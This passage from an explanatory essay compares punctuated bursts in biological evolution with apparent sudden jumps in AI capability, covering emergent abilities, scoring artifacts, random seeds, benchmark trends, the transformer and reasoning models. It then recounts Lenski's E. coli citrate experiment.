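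The 2011 post "Want evolutionary change?" on the blog *Why Evolution Is True* expressed doubt about Uyeda and colleagues' explanation and pointed out that nobody had tested the pattern on traits other than body size.

### Bursts where lineages split

In 2006, Mark Pagel, Chris Venditti and Andrew Meade used DNA to test the link with speciation. All living species in a family tree are equally far in time from their common ancestor, but some have more splits along the path from it. If splitting doesn't affect the amount of genetic change, all the paths should contain about the same amount. If each split adds a burst of change, a path with n splits should contain g + βn, where g is the background change and β is the size of a burst. *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages* describes a similar result for languages, where those with more splits in their past had diverged further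 from their ancestors.

*Genetic evidence for punctuated equilibrium*, in The Scientist, reported that about a third of the evolutionary trees studied, which covered animals, plants and fungi, contained bursts of DNA change associated with the splitting of lineages. Pagel's team attributed about 22 per cent of the DNA changes to these bursts. But Pennell and colleagues object that the correlation does not show that splitting and change happened at the same moment, since a third factor could speed up both.

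In *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025) included the bursts in their reconstruction of the tree. In their model, the change along a branch is the sum of a gradual part, which grows with time, and a "spike" at the split. A spike of 0.1 means about 10 per cent of the sites in a DNA sequence change there. The model also estimates the number of hidden splits, those missing from the tree, and adds a spike for each.

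They compared this model with a gradual one, whose rate could differ between branches. On 200 simulated DNA datasets of 500 sites each, the method identified the true model 150 times, was unsure 50 times and never chose the wrong one. The results on real data varied:

| Data | Result | Share of change at splits |
|---|---|---|
| 11 standard DNA datasets | 5 for bursts, 3 against, 3 uncertain | 9–66% in the five that favoured bursts |
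| Ancient enzymes that help build proteins | Strongly for bursts | 27% |
| 161 Indo-European languages | Strongly for bursts | 24% |
| Squid, octopuses and relatives, 79 living and fossil forms | Strongly for bursts | 99% |

The model implies that fewer than two of 153 anatomical traits would change gradually over 500 million years, while about seven would change at each split. However, some of those traits may not be independent. A lineage that loses its shell also loses every trait that describes the shell's shape, which would look like a burst of separate changes. The model also assigned much abrupt change to the branch leading to the living nautilus, even though the nautilus has the same form as its fossil ancestor near the root of the tree. Douglas and colleagues call this a false positive caused by the many hidden splits on that branch.

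The test is also weak because it offers only two options, and neither allows for bursts between splits. *Convergent evolution of giant size in eurypterids* found that body size in these extinct sea scorpions had evolved in pulses, and that models that allowed a pulse at any time fitted even better than a model that tied change to splits.

In Quanta Magazine's *The Sudden Surges That Forge Evolutionary Trees* (2025), Hunt cautioned that hundreds of fossil datasets remain untested, and Pagel attributed the bursts to extremely rapid adaptation by natural selection, not to a separate process.

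### Large shifts from small steps

Pagel had already argued for ordinary selection using a different method. In *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022) mapped the body sizes of 2,859 mammal species onto their family tree. Their model starts with a random walk and adds a directional shift on a branch only if the better fit justifies the extra complexity.

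It found 417 shifts, which on average changed body size about fivefold. The largest reduction, on a branch of 2.25 million years, made the ancestors of a group of elephant shrews over 100 times lighter. The size of a shift was only weakly related to the length of its branch, and the relationship nearly vanished beyond about 10 million years. Steady change would have produced larger shifts on longer branches, so Pagel and colleagues think it likely that many shifts happened in bursts, perhaps around the time of speciation.

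They also tested whether the bursts required anything unusual, by comparing each shift with the variation that ordinary mutation would supply over the same branch. Mutation generally supplied more than enough. The elephant shrews shrank by an average of 0.0002 per cent per generation, assuming one generation a year. Even if all the shrinking happened in a thousandth of the time, the rate would have been only about 0.2 per cent per generation.

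Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2026), in *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts*, extended the analysis to 21,374 vertebrate species. They found 2,408 shifts in body size, on about 5.9 per cent of branches. These accounted for up to three-quarters of the size divergence that a pure random-walk model would attribute to accumulated random changes. Shifts in body size were therefore important but much rarer than strict punctuated equilibrium requires. Other traits could have changed at splits where size did not.

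### Why lineages stand still and then change

At least five explanations could account for the pattern, and more than one may be right.

| Explanation | Reason for the long stasis | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental shift | The best form stays the same, and selection removes departures from it | Unrelated lineages change together, or respond alike to the same new habitat |
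| Speciation | Interbreeding blends local adaptations away until a population splits off | Change clusters at splits more than between them |
| Gaps in the record | The transition fell in a period that left no fossils | Closer sampling reveals intermediates |
| Extinction | Lineages whose best form moved too fast died out | Extinctions cluster where conditions changed fastest |
| Rare genetic change | The mutation that would help has not yet arisen | Populations in which the trait would help still fail to evolve it |

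Gaps in the fossil record create some of the apparent jumps. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* modelled how limestone accumulates and found that neighbouring samples can be less than a thousand years apart or more than half a million, depending on the sediment. But gaps can't produce stasis. As Eldredge and Gould argued, a trait that followed a steady trend would keep shifting from one sample to the next even in a patchy record.

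The 2026 analysis found that shifts in body size were about 25 per cent larger in water than on land, and about 15 per cent larger on land than in the air. They were also most frequent in water, occurring on 8.1 per cent of branches, compared with 6.2 per cent on land and 3.3 per cent in the air. The best evidence that the environment affects the size of shifts comes from animals that changed habitat. Whales and seals have shifts about as large as those of fish, and bats have shifts similar in size to those of birds. If each lineage's supply of mutations set the size of its shifts, whales should have shifts similar to those of other mammals.

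Habitat and climate are different, though. In its account of the million-year wait, Oregon State University noted that many species stayed much the same while the climate changed dramatically. The giant sea scorpions also evolved independently of oxygen levels and temperature.

Speciation could matter without speeding up evolution. In *On the multiscale dynamics of punctuated evolution* (2024), Duran-Nebreda, Bentley and colleagues recount the idea that local adaptations are short-lived and contribute to long-term trends only when speciation makes them permanent. The apparent burst at a split would then consist of changes that also happen at other times but don't last. In *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* (2020), De Lisle, Punzalan and colleagues propose a different process, in which a population may die out if the best form changes faster than the population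 can adapt. The surviving lineages are then mostly ones that never faced such a large change.

If a change depends on one rare event, the distribution of waiting times should reflect that. When the event is equally likely in every million years, short waits are the most common and about 37 per cent of waits are longer than the average. If a lineage must instead go through 25 equally slow steps, the waits cluster around the average, with a standard deviation of only a fifth of it. In *New species evolve in bursts*, Smith reports that a study of thousands of species favoured single rare events as the origin of new species. But such an event could be a river changing course and dividing a population, so this evidence doesn't show that rare mutations were responsible.

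### From a burst to a rare innovation

We can conclude that a rare innovation caused a burst in the fossil record only if the organisms really changed fast, the lineage had been unable to change earlier, the new trait started the burst, and mutation could rarely have produced that trait.

Fast change is often plausible, but it doesn't imply a large mutation, or even that there were only a few mutations. A geologically brief period can give modest selection plenty of time to act, as it did in the sticklebacks.

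Studies of body size give more reason to doubt that lineages were unable to change earlier. Variation in size was available all along, which suggests that selection was holding the lineages in place. But body size depends on many genes, each with a small effect, and almost any population can evolve to be somewhat larger or smaller. A new way to digest food might depend on a mutation that no member of the population has. The size studies show that a lineage can stay the same even when it has the variation needed to change, but they can't rule out that a lineage lacks the mutation needed for a new kind of trait.

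The order of events is often unknown too. A new trait may open up a habitat, or a new habitat may favour a trait that was previously useless. A group may also diversify long after its innovation, as the parasitoid wasps did. The 2022 study of mammals offers a partial test of whether large jumps coincide with new possibilities. Besides directional shifts in body size, Pagel and colleagues found 119 points at which a clade began to spread over a wider or narrower range of sizes than before, and they mention key innovations as one possible cause of the widening. Only eight of the 119 coincided with a directional shift more often than chance would predict. In mammalian body size, at least, large jumps and changes in the range of sizes seem to be mostly separate events.

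The best clue from fossils to how rarely mutation could produce a trait is how often the trait evolved. Many lineages of sea scorpion became giants independently, so gigantism can't have depended on an extraordinary accident. A trait that evolved only once might have been hard for mutation to produce, but it might also have been easy to produce and useful in only one place, or the first lineage to evolve it might have filled the niche before others could.

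The pattern of stasis and change still puts an upper limit on how long a change took, and if unrelated lineages change at the same time, it suggests a cause outside them. But bones and shells record only form, and a lineage's DNA can keep changing while its form does not, for instance by drifting through a genotype network, a connected set of genotypes with the same trait. A flat stretch in a fossil series, like a plateau in a neural network's training, shows only that the measured quantity stayed the same.

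Suppose a species looks the same for a million years and then gains a new ability within a few thousand. The ability may have required one rare mutation that took that long to occur. It may have required two mutations that were useless separately and had to arise together. Or a dozen mutations with no visible effect may have spread one by one during the million years, until one more made the ability work. All three histories could leave identical fossils. To tell them apart, biologists need to go back to the ancestors, change their genes and see which can still evolve the ability.

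## How sudden capability gains in AI are

AI researchers can retrain a network from scratch with one condition changed and see whether an ability still appears, whereas palaeontologists can't rerun the history of a fossil lineage. AI researchers have used such experiments to investigate whether apparent jumps in ability are real. The evidence differs depending on whether they plot ability against model size or calendar time.

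### Abilities that appear as models grow

Engineers can forecast a language model's loss fairly well from its size and the computation used to train it, but its scores on particular tasks are harder to forecast. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

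"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then did much better at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

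People can easily misread why a model fails. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance on a test of word meanings. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without that redesign.

Some leaps in AI capability look sudden partly because few models were measured. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. The last two sizes differ by a factor of 13, with no model in between, so the rise could have been steep or fairly gradual. A missing layer of rock creates the same uncertainty about how quickly a change between fossils happened.

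### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how answers are scored. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

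| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising accuracy on each token from 0.8 to 0.95 is a moderate improvement, but it raises the score on whole ten-token answers from 11 to 60 per cent. Improvement is hard to detect when scores are very low, because a model with a true score of 0.1 per cent will get nothing right on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

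The same reasoning connects the score to the loss. The loss for one token is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If that loss is ℓ, the model gets the token right with probability e^(−ℓ) and all ten tokens right with probability e^(−10ℓ). Suppose ℓ starts at 0.8 and halves each time the model becomes ten times larger. The scores on whole answers are then 0.03, 2, 14, 37 and 61 per cent, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout.

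Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sharp rise became smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that two scoring rules accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives full credit if the model's top choice is correct and none otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

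Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. They also pointed out that strict scoring of long answers can't explain the jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice, because a program with one wrong character may not run. For someone who needs a working program, the jump in usefulness is real. But pretraining scores each token separately against the actual text, so it rewards raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.8 to 0.9 long before the whole answer is usually right. The model can therefore make this kind of jump without several changes happening together, even on a task where several things must be right at once.

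### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Some jumps in performance remain under smoother scoring. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that emergent abilities disappear when the metric changes, citing abrupt changes on tasks such as modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders), questions about the periodic table, and translation between French and English.

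*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a more direct test, plotting scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam against pretraining loss for networks saved at intermediate points in training. Accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score all began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. The last two measures are continuous, so a strict pass mark can't have created the threshold.

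The sudden rise in MMLU scores may come from models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, rather than from a sudden gain in knowledge of the 57 subjects. A model needs both the format and the knowledge to score well, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the sudden rise to learning the format. If so, scores jump when the model learns a fairly simple skill that lets it display knowledge it may have been gaining steadily.

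### The same training with different random seeds

A random seed is a number that determines a network's starting weights and, often, the order of its training examples. Training with many seeds is like replaying evolution many times. Charts of ability against size usually include only one run at each size, so readers can't separate the effect of size from luck.

Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As network size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the share of successful networks rose gradually.

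A gradual change in the odds of success can produce sudden jumps. Suppose the chance of success is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five successive network sizes. A researcher who trains one network at each size will see a single jump from failure to success 57 per cent of the time. The jump could fall between any two neighbouring sizes, and another researcher repeating the work would often find it in a different place. In most of the other cases, the results would go up and down as size increased.

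The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token, so strict scoring had not created the split. They also found a true threshold. No network with fewer than three layers succeeded on longer numbers, but some with three or more did. That threshold was well below the size at which a typical network succeeded, so someone who trained only one network per size would have overestimated the minimum size needed.

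They saw a similar split in a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They reset its final layers with 80 different random seeds and continued training each copy on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10 per cent, some copies stayed near zero, while others scored 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, or better. Above 20 per cent, every copy scored around 25 per cent or higher. With a 1.5-billion-weight version of the model, every copy reached that level when questions made up only 10 per cent of the mixture. Adding relevant data therefore had much the same effect as using a larger model.

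Size also affects when a network learns a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The runs learned it at widely varying times, and some of the smaller networks never did. Larger networks learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it. Every run stopped after the same number of steps, so a gradual shift towards earlier learning appeared at the end of training as a difference between having the skill and lacking it.

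These experiments used small models because training hundreds of copies of a large one would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models succeeded more reliably, so luck may matter less for the largest models, at least on tasks that are easy for them. Their success on tasks at the edge of their ability could still depend on luck, but developers rarely train enough copies of a flagship model to test this.

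Even a real jump in a score doesn't show that a network has acquired a new mechanism. Krakauer and colleagues argue that "emergence" should refer to a new internal organization that allows a simpler description of the system, and that this change need not be abrupt. A network's internal organization could change while its scores rise smoothly.

### Progress between releases

Benchmark scores give a distorted picture of progress over time because they can't go below zero or above 100 per cent. The research group Epoch AI models the chance that an AI system answers a question correctly as

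1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. With a = 1, if ability rises steadily from 4 units below the difficulty to 4 units above it, in steps of 2, the score goes 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent. A benchmark can therefore go from nearly impossible to nearly solved, with a burst in the middle, while ability improves at a constant rate.

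Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score barely rose in the 352 days after GPT-4's release in March 2023, from GPT-4's 126.2 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus, the model that overtook it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this GPT-4's record run at the top. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the best score might have risen or fallen modestly over this period.

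Progress sped up after OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and developers use reinforcement learning to train it to do this well. Since then, the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The best reasoning model score had reached 162.5 by June 2026.

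A fast trend is different from a break in the trend. If a measure doubles every four months, each new model will seem startling, even though anyone could have predicted it by extending the trend line. In a break, the line shifts upwards or becomes steeper. To look for breaks, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later models from earlier ones. Progress had clearly accelerated since 2023 on three of the measures. The best fit overall used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so it is unclear whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually.

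The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can easily check answers, so the acceleration may not extend to all abilities. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

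Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration of the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The scores of non-reasoning models help explain the early date. Their best score hardly changed in the year before Claude 3 Opus, then rose by 11 points in the year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5. Their average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year nearly as fast as the later trend for reasoning models. Something accelerated progress before reasoning models appeared, or independently of them.

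### When the measure runs out

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a forecast from early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, about five hours. The trend since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster guessed 24 hours to allow for a possible recent acceleration.

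Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which puts growth in the horizon at about tenfold a year since 2024 and about threefold before that. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. Over that time, the old trend would have raised the horizon from five hours to about 6.2 and the faster one to about 7.9, so 12 hours looks like a jump even against the faster trend. But METR first reported 14.5 hours and later corrected it, so a single measurement can be well off. Opus 4.6 also looked like an ordinary release on Epoch AI's index, where it scored slightly below GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released in December.

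An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed to build much longer ones. A test without enough hard tasks can't distinguish a model slightly above its limit from one far above it. Scores will level off while ability keeps rising, and adding harder tasks can then make several months of progress appear all at once.

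Release dates cause a related problem, because companies use some models internally before releasing them. METR assessed Anthropic's progress in October 2026 using Anthropic's own version of the capability index. According to Globaia's summary of that assessment, METR's estimate of the trend was higher than Anthropic's published estimate, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models.

### The transformer as a key innovation

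The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, is a strong candidate for comparison with a key innovation in evolution. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and it largely replaced the LSTM for language. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on any earlier part of the text.

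In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a model could reach the same loss with 1/22,000 of the computation. They trained small LSTMs and transformers, measured how loss fell as computation increased, and extended the trends to the amounts of computation used for training in 2023.

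| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has been more punctuated than the usual smooth curves show, with long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of design.

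But the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM emerged gradually, because it grows with the amount of computation used in training. It was about 8-fold at one fairly easy target for the loss and 29-fold at a harder one, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets. Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. By their estimate, this growth raises the efficiency of a modern transformer relative to an LSTM by about 63 per cent a year without any change in the design, which comes to roughly 19-fold over six years.

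So three events that accounts of key innovations often combine happened separately for the transformer. The design appeared in 2017. It raised performance immediately, but most of its present advantage came later, as computing budgets grew. Its uses multiplied later still. In 2020, GPT-3 popularized giving a model a few examples of a task in its instructions, with no further training, and two years later Wei and colleagues listed dozens of such tasks. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers transformer-based models that handle images, computer code and commands to other software, as well as assistants for medicine, trading and flight operations. The lag resembles that of the parasitoid wasps, but it depended on computing power rather than suitable hosts.

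An innovation that helps mainly at large scale is easy to overlook. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might reduce performance in small models but improve it in large ones. Wei and colleagues had already reported that training models to follow written instructions hurt performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion weights or fewer, but improved it in models with around 68 billion. Another team soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design, so the threshold wasn't fixed.

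These estimates rest on a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer trends by 25 per cent, but better tuning of the LSTMs could shrink the gap. The results also depend on the baseline. A modern transformer that activates only part of its network for each token looks more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

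The transformer also counts as only one case, as diving does in penguins, and researchers single it out because they know it succeeded.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reasoning models came closer to a sudden rise in performance. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on Epoch AI's index in September 2024, up from the previous best of 130 in June. In December the full o1 model reached 142.7, about 7.5 points above the best new non-reasoning model that month. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would. An increase of that size would take about 20 months at the usual growth in training budgets.

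It is harder to say when the innovation appeared. By 2022, researchers were already prompting models to write out intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues reported that this beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion weights. Reinforcement learning is much older, and it needs some successful attempts to reinforce. The public saw a new kind of model in 2024, but at least some of what made it possible had been accumulating for years, as the separate traits that made bird flight possible had.

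Other changes arrived at about the same time. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more computation to answer each question and relied more on reinforcement learning in general, and that these changes overlap with the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models but do not match it exactly. This makes it hard to separate the effects of reasoning models from those of the other changes. Biologists have the same difficulty with traits that evolved only once, such as feathers.

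The gains were also uneven, clear in mathematics and programming but undetectable on WeirdML. As with key innovations, the effects seem to depend on opportunity, in this case on how easily developers can check the answers. An index of test scores doesn't measure the spread of reasoning models to new uses.

### Whether the design changes needed each other

A break in the trend after a new design doesn't show whether the design's parts had to come together. Gundlach and colleagues provide some evidence by removing components from a small modern transformer, first one at a time and then several at once. The components included the methods for encoding word order and adjusting weights. Removing any one usually reduced efficiency by less than a factor of two, so most weren't strictly necessary.

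Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching away from the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. When a test removes parts from a finished system to measure their effects, such a shortfall can mean that the changes helped one another rather than duplicated one another. Suppose either of two changes alone makes training 1.5 times as efficient, and both together make it 3 times as efficient. Removing either one from the finished system halves its efficiency, so each appears to double it. Multiplying the two effects then predicts a 4-fold gain, more than the actual 3-fold gain.

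This example shows mild epistasis in an engineered system. Each change is useful alone and more useful with the other, so a designer or natural selection could add them one at a time. The changes would need to be coordinated only if each were useless or harmful alone.

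## The evolution of citrate use in Lenski's E. coli experiment

Removing parts from a finished transformer shows what each part contributes now, but not whether it helped when engineers first added it. To find that out, researchers need earlier versions of the model. Biologists have earlier versions of the E. coli that evolved to use citrate, because Lenski's laboratory regularly freezes samples of its bacteria.

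### Twelve flasks with an unused food

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical cells. They have grown in separate flasks ever since, as part of his long-term evolution experiment. Each day a researcher moves 1 per cent of every population into fresh liquid, where the cells double six or seven times and use up their food, the sugar glucose, within hours. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes samples, which it can later thaw and grow. The bacteria do not exchange DNA, so mutations from different cells do not recombine.

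The liquid also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces this surplus to a 1950 recipe for experiments in which citrate made penicillin kill bacteria more efficiently. Other laboratories adopted the recipe and never reduced the citrate. *E. coli* can break down citrate inside the cell but cannot bring it in from outside when oxygen is present. Microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. Scientists had reported only one spontaneous mutant that could take in citrate in the presence of oxygen before Lenski's experiment produced another.

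No citrate users appeared in any flask for more than 30,000 generations. By then each population had produced billions of mutations in a genome of 4.6 million letters, so every ordinary one-letter change had probably occurred many times in each flask. If one such change had been enough to let cells use citrate, and had been clearly useful, it should have spread early in several flasks.

In January 2003 a member of the laboratory noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Stray bacteria that eat citrate had caused this before, so the laboratory threw the population out and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. In April the flask turned cloudy again. Tests showed that the cells were *E. coli* living on citrate and carried mutations found only in that flask's population.

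Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then searched the frozen samples for the first citrate users. They found none at generation 31,000. Citrate users made up about 0.5 per cent of the population at generation 31,500, then 15 and 19 per cent in the next two samples, but only 1.1 per cent at generation 33,000, just before they took over. Anyone who tracked only the cloudiness of the flask would have dated the innovation about 1,500 generations too late. The early citrate users grew so poorly on citrate that they may have nearly died out because a mutation helped cells without the new ability use glucose better.

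### The replay experiments

Blount, Borland and Lenski considered two explanations for the delay. The ability might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or earlier mutations in that population might have made the ability easier to evolve, an effect they called potentiation. Under the first explanation, bacteria from every period should have the same small chance of evolving the ability again, whereas under the second, bacteria from later periods should have a higher chance.

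In 2008, Blount, Borland and Lenski reported three experiments in which they restarted evolution from frozen cells. The first repeated the original daily routine for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, they spread huge numbers of cells on plates that contained citrate but no glucose, and waited for colonies to grow.

| Replay experiment | Started from before generation 20,000 | Citrate users evolved | Started from generation 20,000 or later | Citrate users evolved |
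|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers | 12 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Citrate plates, 59 days | 40 | 0 | 300 | 5 |
| Citrate plates, 45 days | 800 | 0 | 2,000 | 8 |

If the starting generation made no difference, successes this concentrated among attempts begun from later generations would occur by chance about 0.9 per cent of the time in the first experiment, 0.07 per cent in the second and 8 per cent in the third. The combined probability is below 1 in 10,000. But with only 17 successes in 3,212 attempts, the experiments provide poor estimates of when the chance of success rose and by how much.

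Even the late bacteria rarely evolved the ability. In follow-up tests, Blount and colleagues estimated that it arose 6.6 times per 10 trillion cells in strains that had already succeeded once. They never saw it arise in the founding strain, so they could only set an upper limit of 3.6 per 10 trillion. A typical one-letter mutation happens over 700 times as often as the ability arose in the late strains. Those strains mutated no faster than the founder in general, so potentiation had made this particular change more accessible.

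In the largest experiment, seven of the eight plates that produced citrate users had several colonies, and one of those had 137. This suggests that a mutation had occurred, and that cells carrying it had multiplied, before the researchers spread the cells on the plates. Yet no colony appeared for at least eight days, although cells that can already use citrate form visible colonies in two. Blount and colleagues inferred that the ability required two mutations, one before plating and one after.

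### Potentiation, actualization and refinement

Lenski's group divides the history of the trait into three stages, defined in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*. In potentiation, mutations make it possible for the trait to evolve. In actualization, one mutation produces the trait, usually in a weak form. In refinement, further mutations improve it.

In the actualization stage, the bacteria gained the ability to use citrate when oxygen was present. *E. coli* has a gene called *citT*, whose protein sits in the cell's membrane and swaps a citrate molecule outside for a smaller molecule, such as succinate, inside. The gene is usually active only when there is no oxygen. Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced 29 strains for *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) and found that every citrate user had at least two side-by-side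 copies of a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters that includes *citT*. The duplication had placed a copy of *citT* behind a neighbouring gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. That promoter works in the presence of oxygen, so the bacteria could use an existing gene to take in citrate under new conditions.

When Blount and colleagues inserted that promoter in front of *citT* in a late strain that couldn't use citrate, the strain gained only a very weak ability to use it. After its glucose ran out, it took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, and in Lenski's flasks the next transfer would have come long before then. Even so, the strain had a 1 per cent advantage over its unaltered parent under the normal routine of daily transfers.

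Each time the cell imports a citrate molecule, it gains six carbon atoms but can lose four, because it exports succinate or a similar molecule in exchange. It needs a supply of these molecules to keep importing citrate. During refinement, a mutation in the promoter of another gene, *dctA*, switched that gene on. The gene makes a transporter that brings succinate back in, so the cell could reuse the same succinate to import more citrate.

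Researchers took some time to recognize how much *dctA* mattered. Blount and colleagues found the mutation in only one of their two strains from generation 33,000, and the strain without it grew better on citrate. They attributed the improvement to extra copies of *citT*, of which one early strain had nine. Researchers later identified *dctA* as the main contributor. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015) report in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* that strains rebuilt with just the *citT* duplication and the *dctA* mutation can use citrate fully.

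The full ability to grow on citrate therefore has a co-requirement, a change that must be combined with others before a function gives its benefit. A cell with the *dctA* mutation still cannot grow on citrate unless *citT* is active. But the two changes did not have to arise together. The duplication gave a small advantage by itself, at least in some strains, so it could persist until the *dctA* mutation occurred in a descendant cell.

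The mutations behind potentiation were harder to identify. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three coexisting branches, one of which later evolved citrate use. In the replays, 8 of 37 strains from that branch evolved citrate use, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two. Blount and colleagues concluded that potentiation involved at least two mutations, one before the branches separated and one within the successful branch. They also gave strains from all three branches, and the founding strain, many copies of the active *citT* arrangement. All of them could then grow on citrate, but only the strain from the successful branch grew quickly and reliably. The effect of the *citT* mutation therefore depended on earlier mutations, an interaction called epistasis.

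The replays provide evidence against the idea that earlier mutations mattered mainly by making the duplication itself more likely, for example by rearranging nearby DNA. Mutation could evidently switch on *citT* in many ways. Among 19 citrate users that had evolved anew, eight had duplications like the original but with different boundaries, and six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted near *citT*. Others had larger duplications, an inversion or a deletion.

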